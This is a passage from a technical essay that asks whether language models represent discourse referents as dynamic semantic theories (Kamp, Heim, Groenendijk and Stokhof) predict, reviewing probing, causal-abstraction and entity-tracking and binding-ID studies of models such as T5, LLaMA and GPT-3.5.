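- The *state claim* is that the model also goes through the same intermediate states. At each point in the text, its activations distinguish the information states that the theory distinguishes, and each sentence changes them as the theory requires.
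- The *format claim* is that the activations are also organised like the theory's objects, for instance with a separate part for each referent and with negated material kept apart from the rest.

When adding a column of figures, a decimal calculator and a binary one go through the same running totals but store them in different formats. A lookup table with all the answers gives the same outputs but has no running totals.

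A model's behaviour can't show which theory is right, because Groenendijk and Stokhof designed dynamic predicate logic to be empirically equivalent to Kamp's theory. A model that handled every pronoun perfectly would support both equally. The state claim doesn't separate them well either. *Combining Montague Semantics and Discourse Representation* (Muskens, 1996) points out that we can view the meaning of a box as a relation between embeddings, which closely resembles the relation between assignments in dynamic predicate logic. A box and a formula can therefore have the same content and differ mostly in format.

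### Is a level of representation necessary?

Semanticists have argued since the 1980s about which of these claims their theories make about people. Kamp's side makes something close to the format claim. Kamp and colleagues write that meanings in the original theory are "instructions to dynamically construct and update a mental representation". They also report, with some approval, that computer scientists regard the theory as a "high level program specification". The theory is therefore a reasonable starting point for looking for boxes in a neural network.

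Groenendijk and Stokhof argue the opposite, using a pair of examples from Barbara Partee. After "I dropped ten marbles and found all of them, except for one", a speaker can add "It is probably under the sofa". After "I dropped ten marbles and found only nine of them", this sounds wrong, even though it is clear that one marble is missing. The two openings have the same truth conditions, as do the two delegate sentences. Many semanticists concluded that the difference had to lie in a level of representation between the words and their meaning. But this follows only if meaning consists only of truth conditions. If the meaning of a sentence is the change it makes to the context, the two openings have different meanings, and the extra level is unnecessary.

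Groenendijk and Stokhof allow that people may represent meanings in their heads, but they reject the stronger claim that a semantic theory needs such representations because they carry information that meaning itself lacks. They want semantics to be a discipline of its own, and call the calculating mind "a metaphor rather than a model". They would presumably find a probing study interesting but irrelevant to their theory.

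Kamp seems to have been wrong that the basic theory needs its boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes this, since dynamic predicate logic and several other systems do without them, but says that some extensions, including the treatments of presupposition and belief reports, still need them. It also questions whether dynamic predicate logic is free of representations, because an assignment gives values to variables, and variables are expressions of a language.

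Heim's file change semantics is harder to classify. Stokhof groups it with Kamp's theory because, in Heim's original presentation, sentences only change files, and the files, not the sentences, have truth conditions. A comparison table in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists its representations as non-essential. This classification better fits the version in the last section, since a file there is just a set of assignment-world pairs.

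Different results about language models bear on different theories. If a model went through the right states but stored them in a format nothing like nested boxes, that would count against extending Kamp's conjecture from people to models, but it would not be a problem for dynamic predicate logic.

Even the claim about format shouldn't cover the names of variables. Köpping (2021), in *The individual parameter*, notes that one listener might store the girl in "A girl is laughing" under x₂₃ and another under x₁₂₃. They would still agree about everything the speaker had committed to, as long as each kept using the same label. Dynamic predicate logic, taken literally, treats the two choices as different meanings, because only ∃x₂₃ sets a value for later uses of x₂₃, but a sensible test of a model's internal states has to ignore that difference.

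### Six predictions

Given a linking assumption, the theories make at least six predictions about a decoder that has just processed "A farmer owns a donkey. He feeds it. He does not own a horse."

1. *A probe can recover the facts about each entity.* All three theories combine information from different sentences. After the second sentence, the activations should encode that the farmer who owns the donkey also feeds it, though no single sentence contains both facts. If a probe can recover only what each sentence states separately, the model has a record of the text and possibly no record of the farmer.

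2. *Each entity has its own index.* A referent, a card and a variable all keep one individual's facts together and apart from everyone else's. Suppose another farmer turns up who owns a mule. A pile of facts without indexes (two farmers, a donkey, a mule, two cases of owning) leaves open who owns which animal. The model should therefore have some signal for *which* entity is involved, separate from the entity's description, and swapping that signal between the farmers should swap their animals. The signal needn't be an arbitrary label like x. Köpping quotes a suggestion by the logician Albert Visser that natural language may reuse a "variable" such as *subject*, in which case something has to stop all the subjects in a text from merging into one individual.

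3. *New entities differ from familiar ones.* In "A farmer came in. A farmer sat down" there are two farmers, but if the second sentence begins with "The farmer", there is only one. The word "farmer" should therefore bring in a fresh index in one case and bring back an old one in the other. A probe could pass this test just by detecting "a" or "the", so the texts must include cases where the article is misleading. "He is a farmer" contains an indefinite but introduces nobody new.

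4. *The model updates its state after each sentence.* Kamp and colleagues want their theory to capture how people process text as it arrives. The DRS for the first sentence is complete, with truth conditions, before the second sentence is added to it. In a model, the combined state should therefore exist at the end of each sentence, before anyone asks a question.

5. *Negation and quantifiers close off referents.* After the third sentence, the farmer and the donkey should be available to a later pronoun, and the horse should not. A model that merely keeps a list of the nouns it has read would treat all three alike.

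6. *The model interprets parts of a sentence against local contexts.* "Theo's wife is a doctor" presupposes that Theo has a wife. "If Theo has a wife, Theo's wife is a doctor" does not, because the "if" part supplies that information to the rest of the sentence. While the model processes the second half, its activations should therefore include the supposition that Theo has a wife, and once the sentence is over they should no longer treat this as settled.

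Like the beaker experiments, the first two predictions are weak tests of a discourse theory, because a database with one row per individual would also satisfy them. The theories' predictions about negation and local contexts are stronger tests.

The prediction about when a model updates its state needs an extra assumption, that processing follows the order in which the theory combines updates. In dynamic predicate logic, we can apply three sentences to an assignment one at a time, or first combine them into a single relation and apply that, and the result is the same. A system that left the sentences unprocessed until somebody asked a question would therefore still reach the right state. A model that relies on retrieving information on demand would contradict the assumption but not the logic.

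The prediction about closed-off referents also needs care because English is sometimes more permissive than the rules. Groenendijk and Stokhof themselves list exceptions to their basic system, such as "Every player chooses a pawn. He puts it on square one". The rules for "every" should prevent "he" and "it" from referring back to the player and the pawn, yet the text is acceptable English. Researchers who label their data strictly by the rules will count a model as wrong when it interprets this text correctly.

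According to Kamp and colleagues, a reader who meets "Theo's wife" in a text that hasn't said Theo is married usually adds the wife to the context and reads on. Semanticists call this repair *accommodation*, and it complicates predictions about local contexts. A model that shows no sign of trouble at an unsupported presupposition may have missed the presupposition or accommodated it.

### The horse test

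The theories differ most after "He does not own a horse", because a discourse representation structure (DRS) keeps the horse in its inner box and the other two theories drop it. The sentence could therefore test the format of a model's internal state, by showing whether the state still represents a horse, marked as unavailable to later pronouns, or only a farmer who doesn't own one.

Probing the vector at the word "horse" would not show whether a model handles negation as dynamic predicate logic does, because a decoder keeps the vectors of all earlier tokens for as long as the text is in its context. The probe would find information about a horse either way. Similarly, a person can remember hearing the word "horse" without having any horse in mind as a topic, and that memory would not be evidence against the theory.

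The test has to use later tokens instead, such as the full stop or the first word of the next sentence. The vectors there contain only what the model has carried forward, so they are a better guide to the state that the sentence leaves behind. Even so, attention can copy traces of a recent word into them. A control text such as "He does not like horse racing" would help, because it contains the word "horse" and introduces no horse, in any box. There are then three results to tell apart:

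| What a probe finds at later tokens | What it fits |
|---|---|
| A horse that is available to pronouns | None of the three theories |
| A horse marked as unavailable, with a clearer trace than in the control text | A DRS with an inner box |
| No more trace of a horse than in the control text, and a farmer without one | A file or a set of assignments |

A continuation such as "It would eat too much" complicates matters because "it" refers to the horse that the farmer would have if he had one, and a reader must be able to recover that referent. An inner box could store it, but a transformer can also look back at the word "horse" itself, so success with this continuation wouldn't show that the model had stored a box.

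### Why a set of possibilities can't be a list

An information state is a set of possibilities, and it is tempting to imagine the model storing that set one possibility at a time. Simple arithmetic rules this out. Suppose a text introduces ten objects and seven boxes (ordinary cardboard boxes this time), and each object is in one of them. The first object can be in any of seven places, and so can each of the others, so the number of arrangements is

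7¹⁰ = 282,475,249.

Before the text reveals where anything is, the information state contains every possible arrangement of objects in boxes. Recording an arbitrary set of arrangements takes one yes-or-no entry for each possible arrangement, or about 35 megabytes, even for this tiny story with no people, no times and no relation except being in a box. A residual stream vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds 8 kilobytes.

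A model can therefore match an information state only by matching a compressed code for it. One such code is a table with a row for each of the ten objects and a column for each of the seven boxes, where a tick means that the object could still be in that box. The table needs only seventy entries. "The key is in the third box" reduces the possible arrangements to 7⁹, or 40,353,607, and removes six ticks from the key's row.

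But the table can't represent every state. "The key is in the same box as the coin" also leaves 7⁹ arrangements, yet both objects could still be in any of the seven boxes, so the ticks don't change. If a reader then learns that the coin is in the second box, they know the key is there too, but this can't be inferred from the table. A list of propositions marked true, false or unknown, like the one Li and colleagues use, has the same gap unless it includes "the key and the coin are in the same box" as a proposition.

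A DRS avoids the problem because it needs only one condition for the key and the coin, however many arrangements are possible. In this respect it is already a compressed code, and its size depends on the length of the text. The text itself is compressed in the same way, which may be one reason for a transformer to keep each fact at the tokens that state it.

The format claim makes sense for boxes but is hopeless for literal sets of possibilities. For the sets, only the state claim remains, and researchers can test it through its consequences. For example, if a text links the key's location to the coin's and later says where the coin is, they can check whether the model's encoding of the key's location also changes.

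### Control tasks for probes

A high probe score can reflect what the probe learned from its training labels as well as what the model encodes. Hewitt and Liang (2019) demonstrated this with *control tasks*, in which they gave words random labels and trained probes to predict them. Random labels have nothing to do with language, so a probe that predicts them well must be memorising. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) reports that, for some tasks, probes often score about as well on random labels as on real ones. The important measure is therefore the gap between the two scores, which Hewitt and Liang call *selectivity*.

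Random labels are a fairly weak baseline for testing a theory of discourse, though, because a probe for available referents could easily outperform them by detecting nouns. Jin and Rinard propose a stronger baseline for their own case, a model trained on small programs that steer a robot around a grid. They keep the model and the programs the same but change the meaning of the commands, then train a second probe to predict where the robot would be under the changed rules. If the first probe does better than the second, some of its accuracy comes from the model's states, as long as the changed rules are no harder to learn in general.

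The same idea applies to pronouns. One could label a set of texts by Kamp's accessibility rules, then label them again by a rival rule on which every indefinite leaves an available referent, even under negation. If a probe recovers Kamp's labels more accurately even though the rival rule is simpler, that is evidence for the prediction about negation in particular, which a comparison with random labels could not provide. Jin and Rinard warn that suitable baselines are hard to construct outside artificial languages, but semanticists have already written many of the rival rules needed here.

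### Causal abstraction

Probes don't show whether the model uses the information they find. *Causal abstraction*, which Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks, is a systematic way to test this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) sets out its definitions. An algorithm is a graph of variables, each computed from the ones before it. An *alignment map* is a reversible function that translates a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of them reserved for each of the algorithm's inner variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching coordinates in the network.

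Take an algorithm with one inner variable, A, the set of referents available after a sentence. Its output is whether "It is grey" is an acceptable continuation. The test, an *interchange intervention*, goes like this:

1. Run the algorithm on "The farmer does not own a donkey". A contains only the farmer, so the output is "no".
2. Replace A with the value it has for "The farmer owns a donkey". A now includes the donkey, so the output becomes "yes".
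3. Run the network on both sentences and translate the activations with the alignment map.
4. Copy the coordinates for A from the second run into the first, translate back, and let the network finish.
5. Check whether the network's answer is also "yes".

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the percentage of these swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm, measured on pairs of texts held out from training. The activation patching with the beakers was a simpler, related method in which the researchers chose the vectors by hand. In Geiger and colleagues' *distributed alignment search*, the computer learns the alignment map by adjusting it until the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts.

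A high score on these two sentences wouldn't distinguish the theory's algorithm from one whose only variable is whether the sentence contains "not", because both make the same predictions for them. The texts also need to include cases such as Karttunen's "failed to find an answer" and "didn't fail to find an answer", where looking for "not" gives the wrong result.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

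The more serious worry is the alignment map. Geiger and colleagues restrict it to linear maps, which essentially rotate the activations. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this, and Sutter and colleagues asked what happens without the restriction. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
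- No layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

If a layer still contains everything about the input, a complicated enough map can recover the input, compute the algorithm's variable from it, and then choose activations that lead to the required output. The map then performs the computation that is attributed to the network.

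A proof that such a map exists doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn it from limited data, and Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme case of overfitting. Their experiments are therefore at least as worrying as the theorem. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana", and an algorithm whose inner variable records the order of the names. They tested the algorithm on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The algorithm also fitted the two smallest trained models, though less well, and these models never learned to do the task.

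Linear maps gave much more sensible results. With the largest model, they fit almost perfectly only at the end of training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance. Flexible maps did not always fit in practice, either. In a smaller experiment with a network that compared pairs of vectors, accuracy for one implausible algorithm stayed near 50% with every map Sutter and colleagues tried, although they suspect that a larger map would have succeeded.

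This is the *non-linear representation dilemma*. If researchers allow any map, they could probably find Kamp's boxes in an untrained network. If they allow only linear maps, they may miss information that a model encodes non-linearly, and there is good evidence that models encode some concepts this way. Researchers had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be and never settled it.

For now, the shape of the map has to be part of the linking assumption, and researchers should choose it before they see the results. If a linear map finds discourse referents in a trained network, and the same procedure fails to find them in an untrained copy, the claim to have found them is worth taking seriously. Failing to find them in the trained network is weaker evidence, because it counts only against linearly encoded discourse referents.

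## Can the facts about each entity be read out of a model?

The first prediction was that a probe can recover what a text has established about each entity, even when no single sentence states it. Li and colleagues were the first to test this, using beakers in half of their study. Their results looked encouraging in 2021. Two years later, other researchers split the beaker results into easy and hard cases and found that the probe had failed on almost all the hard ones.

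### Beakers and text adventures

The beaker texts come from Alchemy, a dataset of instructions that people wrote for sets of seven beakers. The other half of the study uses TextWorld, a program that generates simple adventure games. A TextWorld text describes a room, then alternates between the player's commands and the game's replies. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned BART and T5 on these texts, training them a little further to predict how such texts continue.

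TextWorld is more interesting for dynamic semantics because its games leave some facts uncertain. In Alchemy, the opening lists the contents of every beaker and each instruction has a definite result, so the information state never contains more than one possibility. In a TextWorld game, if the player hasn't yet tried the old key in the door, the text doesn't establish whether it fits. Working out exactly what a player could infer is hard, so Li and colleagues trained a separate neural network, a BART model, to decide which propositions to label "unknown".

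Their probe has three parts:

1. The *proposition embedder* turns a proposition into a vector, p. It puts the proposition into English ("the second beaker has 2 red"), runs the sentence through the same encoder and averages the vectors of its tokens.
2. The *localizer* selects the tokens to read from and averages their vectors into a single vector, e. For a beaker, these are the tokens of its opening description. For a TextWorld entity, they are all its mentions.
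3. The *linear classifier* compares p with e. In TextWorld, it computes a score pᵀWe + b for each of the values true, false and unknown, with a separate W and b for each value, and the highest score wins. In Alchemy, it applies a linear map to e and picks the contents whose p matches the result best.

Training adjusts only the classifier. An entity counts as correct if the probe gets every proposition about it right, and a whole state counts as correct if the probe gets every entity in the text right.

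| Percentage correct | Alchemy, whole states | Alchemy, beakers | TextWorld, whole states | TextWorld, entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, pretrained and fine-tuned | 14.3 | 75.5 | 53.8 | 96.9 |
| T5, pretrained only | 4.3 | 74.1 | 38.9 | 94.3 |
| Fine-tuned without pretraining | 1.5 | 62.8 | 14.4 | 81.2 |
| Random weights | 0.4 | 64.9 | 11.3 | 74.5 |
| Guess that nothing has changed | 0.0 | 62.7 | 9.7 | 74.1 |
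| Guess the most frequent final state | 0.0 | 32.4 | 1.8 | 81.8 |

The information the probe finds seems to come mostly from ordinary pretraining. The probe gets 74.1% of beakers right on a T5 that never trained on Alchemy, but on a network trained only on Alchemy, it does no better than guessing that nothing has changed.

If a model kept something like Heim's file, the facts about an entity should also be in one place. In Alchemy, they roughly are. The probe does best when it reads from the right beaker's description, especially the colour word, and barely beats the 32.4% from guessing when it reads from another beaker's. In TextWorld, Li and colleagues paired each entity with another at random and tried to recover the facts about one from the other's tokens, such as the facts about the chest from "old key". With T5, this worked almost as well as using the right entity's tokens (93.2% of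 entities right, compared with 94.6%). With BART, the probe got 50.2% of whole states right either way.

So there is hardly any sign of a separate card for the chest. The encoder may have spread information about the whole room across all the tokens, or the probe may have been able to guess most of the answers without any information about the chest.

### Unchanged or empty

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, looked at which beakers the probe got right. An instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7% of the beakers in the test still had their original contents. Another 24.9% had started with some liquid and ended up empty. These are easy too, because "Drain the fourth beaker" means that beaker is empty, whatever it held before. In the remaining 12.4% of cases, the probe has to combine the opening description with later instructions. It got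 86.8% of the easy cases right and 3.1% of the others.

Li and colleagues had published an error analysis for BART that fits this diagnosis. The probe was wrong for 13.3% of the beakers that no instruction had changed and 44.6% of those that had changed. Its wrong answers were always either the beaker's original contents (36.8% of errors) or "empty" (63.2%). In effect, the probe was sorting beakers into "unchanged" and "empty", and neither category fits a beaker that has just been topped up.

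The TextWorld scores have a similar problem. Some propositions are true in every game, such as that the chest of drawers is in the bedroom. Even after excluding these, Kim and Schuster reached 88.5% accuracy by giving each proposition its most common answer in the training data, regardless of the text. This makes the probe's 96.9% less impressive and may also explain why probing the wrong entity's tokens worked almost as well as probing the right one's.

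They also objected to the patching experiment because the text that supplied the new vectors always ended with an instruction to drain that beaker. The patch may therefore have carried over only a trace of the word "drain". A better version would take the vectors from a text whose last instruction doesn't by itself reveal the beaker's final state.

The reanalysis doesn't address one result that supports the original study. Li and colleagues also trained a BART decoder to write out the final state from the encoder's vectors, and it got 53.5% of whole states right, against 7.6% for the linear probe and none with a random encoder. The missing information could be in the vectors in a non-linear form. But a decoder is a large network that could work out the effects of the instructions by itself, so this result is subject to the non-linear representation dilemma.

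The beaker results show that the encoders marked which beakers the text had changed or emptied, but not that they recorded what each one contained. The study also left open the harder parts of the theories and what a decoder does.

### The box task

Kim and Schuster designed a new test without these shortcuts. Knowing what is typical in the world shouldn't help a model, as it would if the text put eggs in a bowl. No single word should reveal the answer, so the test has no instruction to empty a box. Any worked examples should share little vocabulary with the test, and a model shouldn't be able to succeed by copying an example and changing the nouns.

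A short text in this style would be "Box 1 contains the key and the coin. Box 2 contains the drum. Move the coin from Box 1 to Box 2. Remove the drum from Box 2." The model then has to complete "Box 2 contains", and the right answer is "the coin". The real texts have seven boxes with up to three objects each, followed by up to twelve operations that put objects in, take them out or move them. An answer counts as correct only if it lists everything in the box and nothing else.

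The scores are broken down by how many operations affected the box in question, because if none did, the model only has to copy the opening description. They are compared with a fairly strong baseline that picks up to three objects at random from the clauses that mention the box.

The task tests only behaviour, but if a model can't name the contents of a box, there is little reason to search the model's internal states for that box's file card.

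GPT-3 and Flan-T5 (a version of T5 trained to follow instructions) mostly repeated the original contents. Only GPT-3.5 consistently beat the baseline when the contents had changed. After seven operations on a box, it still gave a perfect answer more than a quarter of the time. It did only slightly worse when the worked examples were about a furby in Container A, so it wasn't just filling in a template. GPT-4 did considerably better, though its accuracy also fell as the number of operations grew.

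Two variants come closer to what discourse theories are about. In one, the text can include an instruction like "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6", which doesn't name the objects. In the other, the boxes may hold a red guitar and a blue one, so a reader can understand "Move the guitar from Box 2" only by knowing which guitar is in Box 2 at that point. The meaning of the definite phrase "the guitar" therefore depends on the current information state, as in Heim's theory. GPT-3.5 got some of these right, but its performance quickly fell toward the random baseline as the number of operations grew.

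Smaller models can learn the basic task. After fine-tuning on it, T5 was almost perfect on new texts of the same kind. When trained on sequences of at most two operations, it still got more than 45% right on longer ones. The same network with random starting weights mostly answered that the box was empty, so pretraining had helped T5 learn the task. When the training and test texts included the two harder variants, nearly all of T5's mistakes were on the instructions that depended on context.

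### Does tracking entities require training on code?

The GPT-3.5 models were trained on a lot of code as well as text, while GPT-3 was trained mostly on text. Every GPT-3.5 model that Kim and Schuster tested, including one not trained on human feedback, beat every GPT-3 model. They suggested that training on code helps because programming requires keeping track of the value of each variable. If so, the result would fit well with dynamic predicate logic, which took its notion of meaning from programs.

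But OpenAI had published little about how the two series differed. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) therefore compared open models with versions that had received further training on code. Code Llama clearly beat Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-Coder beat DeepSeek at 7 billion. The gains were minor for the 7-billion-parameter Llama and for Gemma. Further training on mathematics brought no consistent benefit. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Code Llama tuned to follow instructions, got 64.9% right when at least one operation had affected the box.

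The comparison is good evidence that more training on code helps, but it is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the code rather than the extra training. Code Llama was trained on another 500 billion tokens, and the study has no Llama trained on that many extra tokens of ordinary prose. The comparison with mathematics is also uneven, as Kim and colleagues point out, because one of the mathematics datasets was about a hundred times smaller than Code Llama's code.

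The box task reads rather like a program, which could favour models trained on many programs. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, replaced it with short stories. In one, Lila picks up a bookmark, places it into a bag and moves it to a drawer. The model should assign a higher probability to "Later, Lila picked up the bookmark from the drawer" than to a continuation with the wrong location. Pythia, a family of open models, reached human-level accuracy at 410 million parameters, and two models of about 70 billion parameters were near perfect. The 43 people in the comparison chose correctly 79.3% of the time.

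Those results probably overstate the models' ability a little. People had at most 40 seconds to read a story before the question appeared, while a transformer can attend to the whole story as it answers. The models also only had to prefer one continuation to another, and in some of the published examples the wrong one takes the object from a place that the story never mentions. A model could get those right just by preferring words that have already occurred. But accuracy hardly changed when nonsense words replaced the objects, so the models weren't relying on where bookmarks usually are.

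Pythia's training data includes some code, so Drożdż and Heilbron can't say whether a model could do this without it. Results from much smaller models suggest that the kind of prose matters too. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) compares models trained on the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* with models trained on the texts from BabyLM, a research challenge that limits training data to roughly the amount of language a child encounters. The *Britannica* models are often better at tracking entities, though worse at judging grammar.

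Scores at this scale need checking, however. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) reports that untrained models score about 42% on BabyLM's entity-tracking test, well above chance, because of how the test scores answers of different lengths. This problem affects *masked* language models, which learn by filling in gaps. In that study, these models did best on the texts with the most operations, which is the reverse of what real tracking would produce.

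Training on code helps with the box task, but nobody has shown that a model needs it to follow who put what where in a story.

### Where current models stand

Newer models are much better than GPT-3 at tracking the state of entities. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 could track state on three tasks, especially with a *chain of thought*, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Models from the previous generation started the tasks correctly but often went wrong after a number of steps.

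In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Code Llama 13B and Llama 3.1 70B on three new kinds of text about boxes, which they expected to cause errors. The table gives the share of texts in which the model wrongly left the object out of its answer.

| What happens in the text | Code Llama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The peach leaves Box 1 and then goes into Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |
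| "The pill" is in Box 0 and "the pill" is also in Box 3. The one in Box 0 is removed. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The hat is in Box 3, but the instruction is to remove it from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |

The peach example is the fairest test of the three, and the larger model passes it. The other two examples are odd English. Under Heim's familiarity condition, the second mention of "the pill" should go on the same card as the first, so the text describes one pill in two places. "Remove the hat from Box 0" presupposes that the hat is in Box 0. A cooperative reader might decide the writer mixed up the boxes and take the hat out anyway.

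Most operations in the box task also name the object, so a model can often find the answer by picking the right nouns out of the text, without tracking the intermediate states. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, used instructions that name only positions, such as "swap 1 and 2", for four letters in four boxes. When the models had to answer immediately, the twelve that were competent at the task, all with at most 14 billion parameters, averaged 4.1% after four or more swaps, compared with 4.2% for chance. When the models wrote down the arrangement after every swap, the best of them, Qwen3-14B, got 99.7% right after 24 swaps.

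Larger commercial models vary enormously on a similar task. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, measured how many swaps a model could follow before it no longer usually gave the right location for an object. They tested many models both with and without a separate reasoning phase before the answer:

| Model | Swaps without reasoning | Swaps with reasoning |
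|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 131 | at least 328 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97 | at least 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46 | 46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | at least 700 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 550 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 | has no reasoning mode |

The prompt asked for a single number, but an answer also counted if the model wrote out the swaps first and ended on the right number. The middle column therefore doesn't measure only what a model can compute without writing out the steps. Even so, 131 swaps is far more than the box task required in 2023.

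The models' failures are at least as informative. At and beyond its limit, a model could still report the last swap 89% of the time, and it could answer 96% of the time if the prompt stated the final arrangement. Yet it located objects no better than chance from the swaps alone. The first prediction distinguished a record of the text from a record of the entity it describes, such as the farmer, and these models had kept only the record of the text.

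If a decoder answers immediately, a probe may be able to read the facts about an entity only in part, or only at certain moments. Tang and colleagues, for instance, could recover the contents of the box being asked about much better than those of all the boxes at once. When a model writes out its steps, the state is in the text and can be read without a probe. The model also uses this written state. When Xin replaced one of the written arrangements with a wrong one, Qwen3-14B continued from the wrong arrangement in at least 97% of cases and almost never went back to the original swaps to correct it.

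## How do models keep one entity's facts apart from another's?

Most texts mention several entities of the same kind, so a model also has to keep track of which facts belong to which entity. Take this text:

> Ana lives in Lima and works as a judge. Ben lives in Oslo and works as a chef. Cara lives in Rome and works as a pilot.

A bare list of the three people, three cities and three jobs would fit thirty-six different texts, because there are six ways to match the cities to the people and six ways to match the jobs. Researchers call the link between Ben and Oslo a *binding*.

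In a discourse representation structure (DRS), the conditions lives-in(y, Oslo) and works-as(y, chef) belong together because both contain Ben's referent, y. The second of the six predictions was that a model has a similar index for each person, so swapping Ana's index with Ben's would make the model swap their cities. Researchers have found such an index, and it explains models' answers very well in short texts but less well in long ones.

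### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model gives a person and the facts about that person matching tags, which they call *binding IDs*. To answer a question about Ben, the model looks for the city whose tag matches Ben's. In the simplest version of the idea, the model just adds the tag to the vector for the word:

- vector at a person's name = f_E(person) + b_E(k)
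- vector at a city = f_A(city) + b_A(k)

Here k is the number of the pair. The vector at "Ben" is f_E(Ben) + b_E(2), and the vector at "Oslo" is f_A(Oslo) + b_A(2). The tag for people and the tag for cities can be different vectors, as long as the model can match them.

Most of the experiments used LLaMA 30B and texts about two people, each of whom "lives in the capital city of" some country. The correct answer was the city, so the model also had to recall the country's capital. The experiments are easier to follow if the text simply says that Ana lives in Lima and Ben lives in Oslo.

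Feng and Steinhardt first replaced the vector at one city with a vector from another text. Suppose the other text begins "Dev lives in Cairo". Cairo is the first city there, so its vector has the first tag. If that vector replaces Lima's, the model should answer that Ana lives in Cairo and that Ben still lives in Oslo. The model's answers did change this way. The researchers kept the vectors at all later words of the text fixed, so the change couldn't have spread through them.

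They then checked whether the tag was just the word's location in the text. The models they studied apply position information inside each attention step instead of storing it in the residual stream, so they could change a vector's apparent position without changing the vector itself. Swapping the apparent positions of the two people had almost no effect on the answers. Swapping those of the cities had a small effect, because the model slightly favoured whichever city appeared later, no matter who lived there.

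The most direct test was to swap the tags. If we average the vectors at the second person's name over many texts and subtract the same average for the first person, the names cancel and only b_E(2) − b_E(1) remains. Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples, added it to the first person's vector and subtracted it from the second person's. They did the same for the cities. The table gives the percentage of answers that were right according to the original text.

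| What they exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 100% |
| The cities' tags | 0% | 3% |
| The people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

With only two cities to choose from, a score near zero means that the model placed each person in the other's city. Exchanging both sets of tags makes the original pairs match again, and the model again answered correctly. This is strong evidence, because an edit that only damaged the vectors would have made the answers worse when applied twice. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

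The tags also work in texts other than the ones they come from. Feng and Steinhardt removed the tags from texts about three people and replaced them with tags from other tasks. The model got 80% right with tags from sentences about which fruit each person likes, compared with 88% with tags from the original task and about 33% for guessing. Tags from sentences about coloured shapes gave 71%, and tags from a task in which whole biographies replaced single words gave only 47%.

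Models can also reason with the exchanged facts. In a harder task for LLaMA 65B, the question added a fact, such as that the person living in Paris likes tan, and asked which colour somebody likes. Accuracy was 73–79% without edits, fell to 24–28% when the researchers exchanged one set of tags, and returned to 71–77% when they exchanged both.

But models don't use binding IDs for every task. When a 13-billion-parameter model called Tulu had to track which letter stood for "positive" and which for "negative" in a multiple-choice question, the vectors at the end of each option contained the option and its letter together. Replacing these vectors with ones from a text where the letters were swapped almost completely reversed the model's answers. If the model had been using binding IDs, the replacement should have changed nothing, because each option had the same position in both texts and so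 would have had the same tag.

The tags also lie in a continuous space, unlike a logician's variables, which are either the same or different. Feng and Steinhardt made new tags by adding and subtracting multiples of existing ones, and these usually worked as long as they were far enough apart. When two tags were close together, the model mixed up the people they marked.

### Tags that follow the order of mention

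Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the model represents the order of the pairs, which researchers number 1, 2 and 3 for convenience, although any set of distinct tags could keep the pairs apart. They used a version of the box task with one object in each box and no operations, and looked for the directions along which the vectors at the box's letter in the question varied most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the boxes' positions along one of these directions followed their order in the list.

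This is an *order index* (Dai and colleagues call it an "ordering ID"), and moving along it changes the answer. In the running example, moving Ana's vector one step along the direction should change her city from Lima to Oslo, and two steps should change it to Rome. With boxes, the answers moved down the list roughly as expected. In one text, successive steps produced the second object, the third, the third again and then the fifth. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the list covers a range of values, so a step of fixed size sometimes stays within a range or jumps over one.

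An order index records the order in which the boxes appear, not how many words come before them. Adding a phrase such as "I will find out that" to the start of a text moves every box several tokens later without changing their order, and this made almost no difference to the signal.

Another control gives less support to the idea that the signal represents binding. Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts so that the objects and boxes appeared in the same order but were "scattered around", with no object in any box. The order indexes of objects and boxes remained strongly correlated. The signal therefore mostly records that the apple and Box E both came first, whether or not the text relates them. When the text does put the apple in Box E, the model can use their shared order index to match them.

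The study examined only the vectors in the question, so it doesn't explain how a model assigns the numbers while it processes the text.

### Reading propositions from the tags

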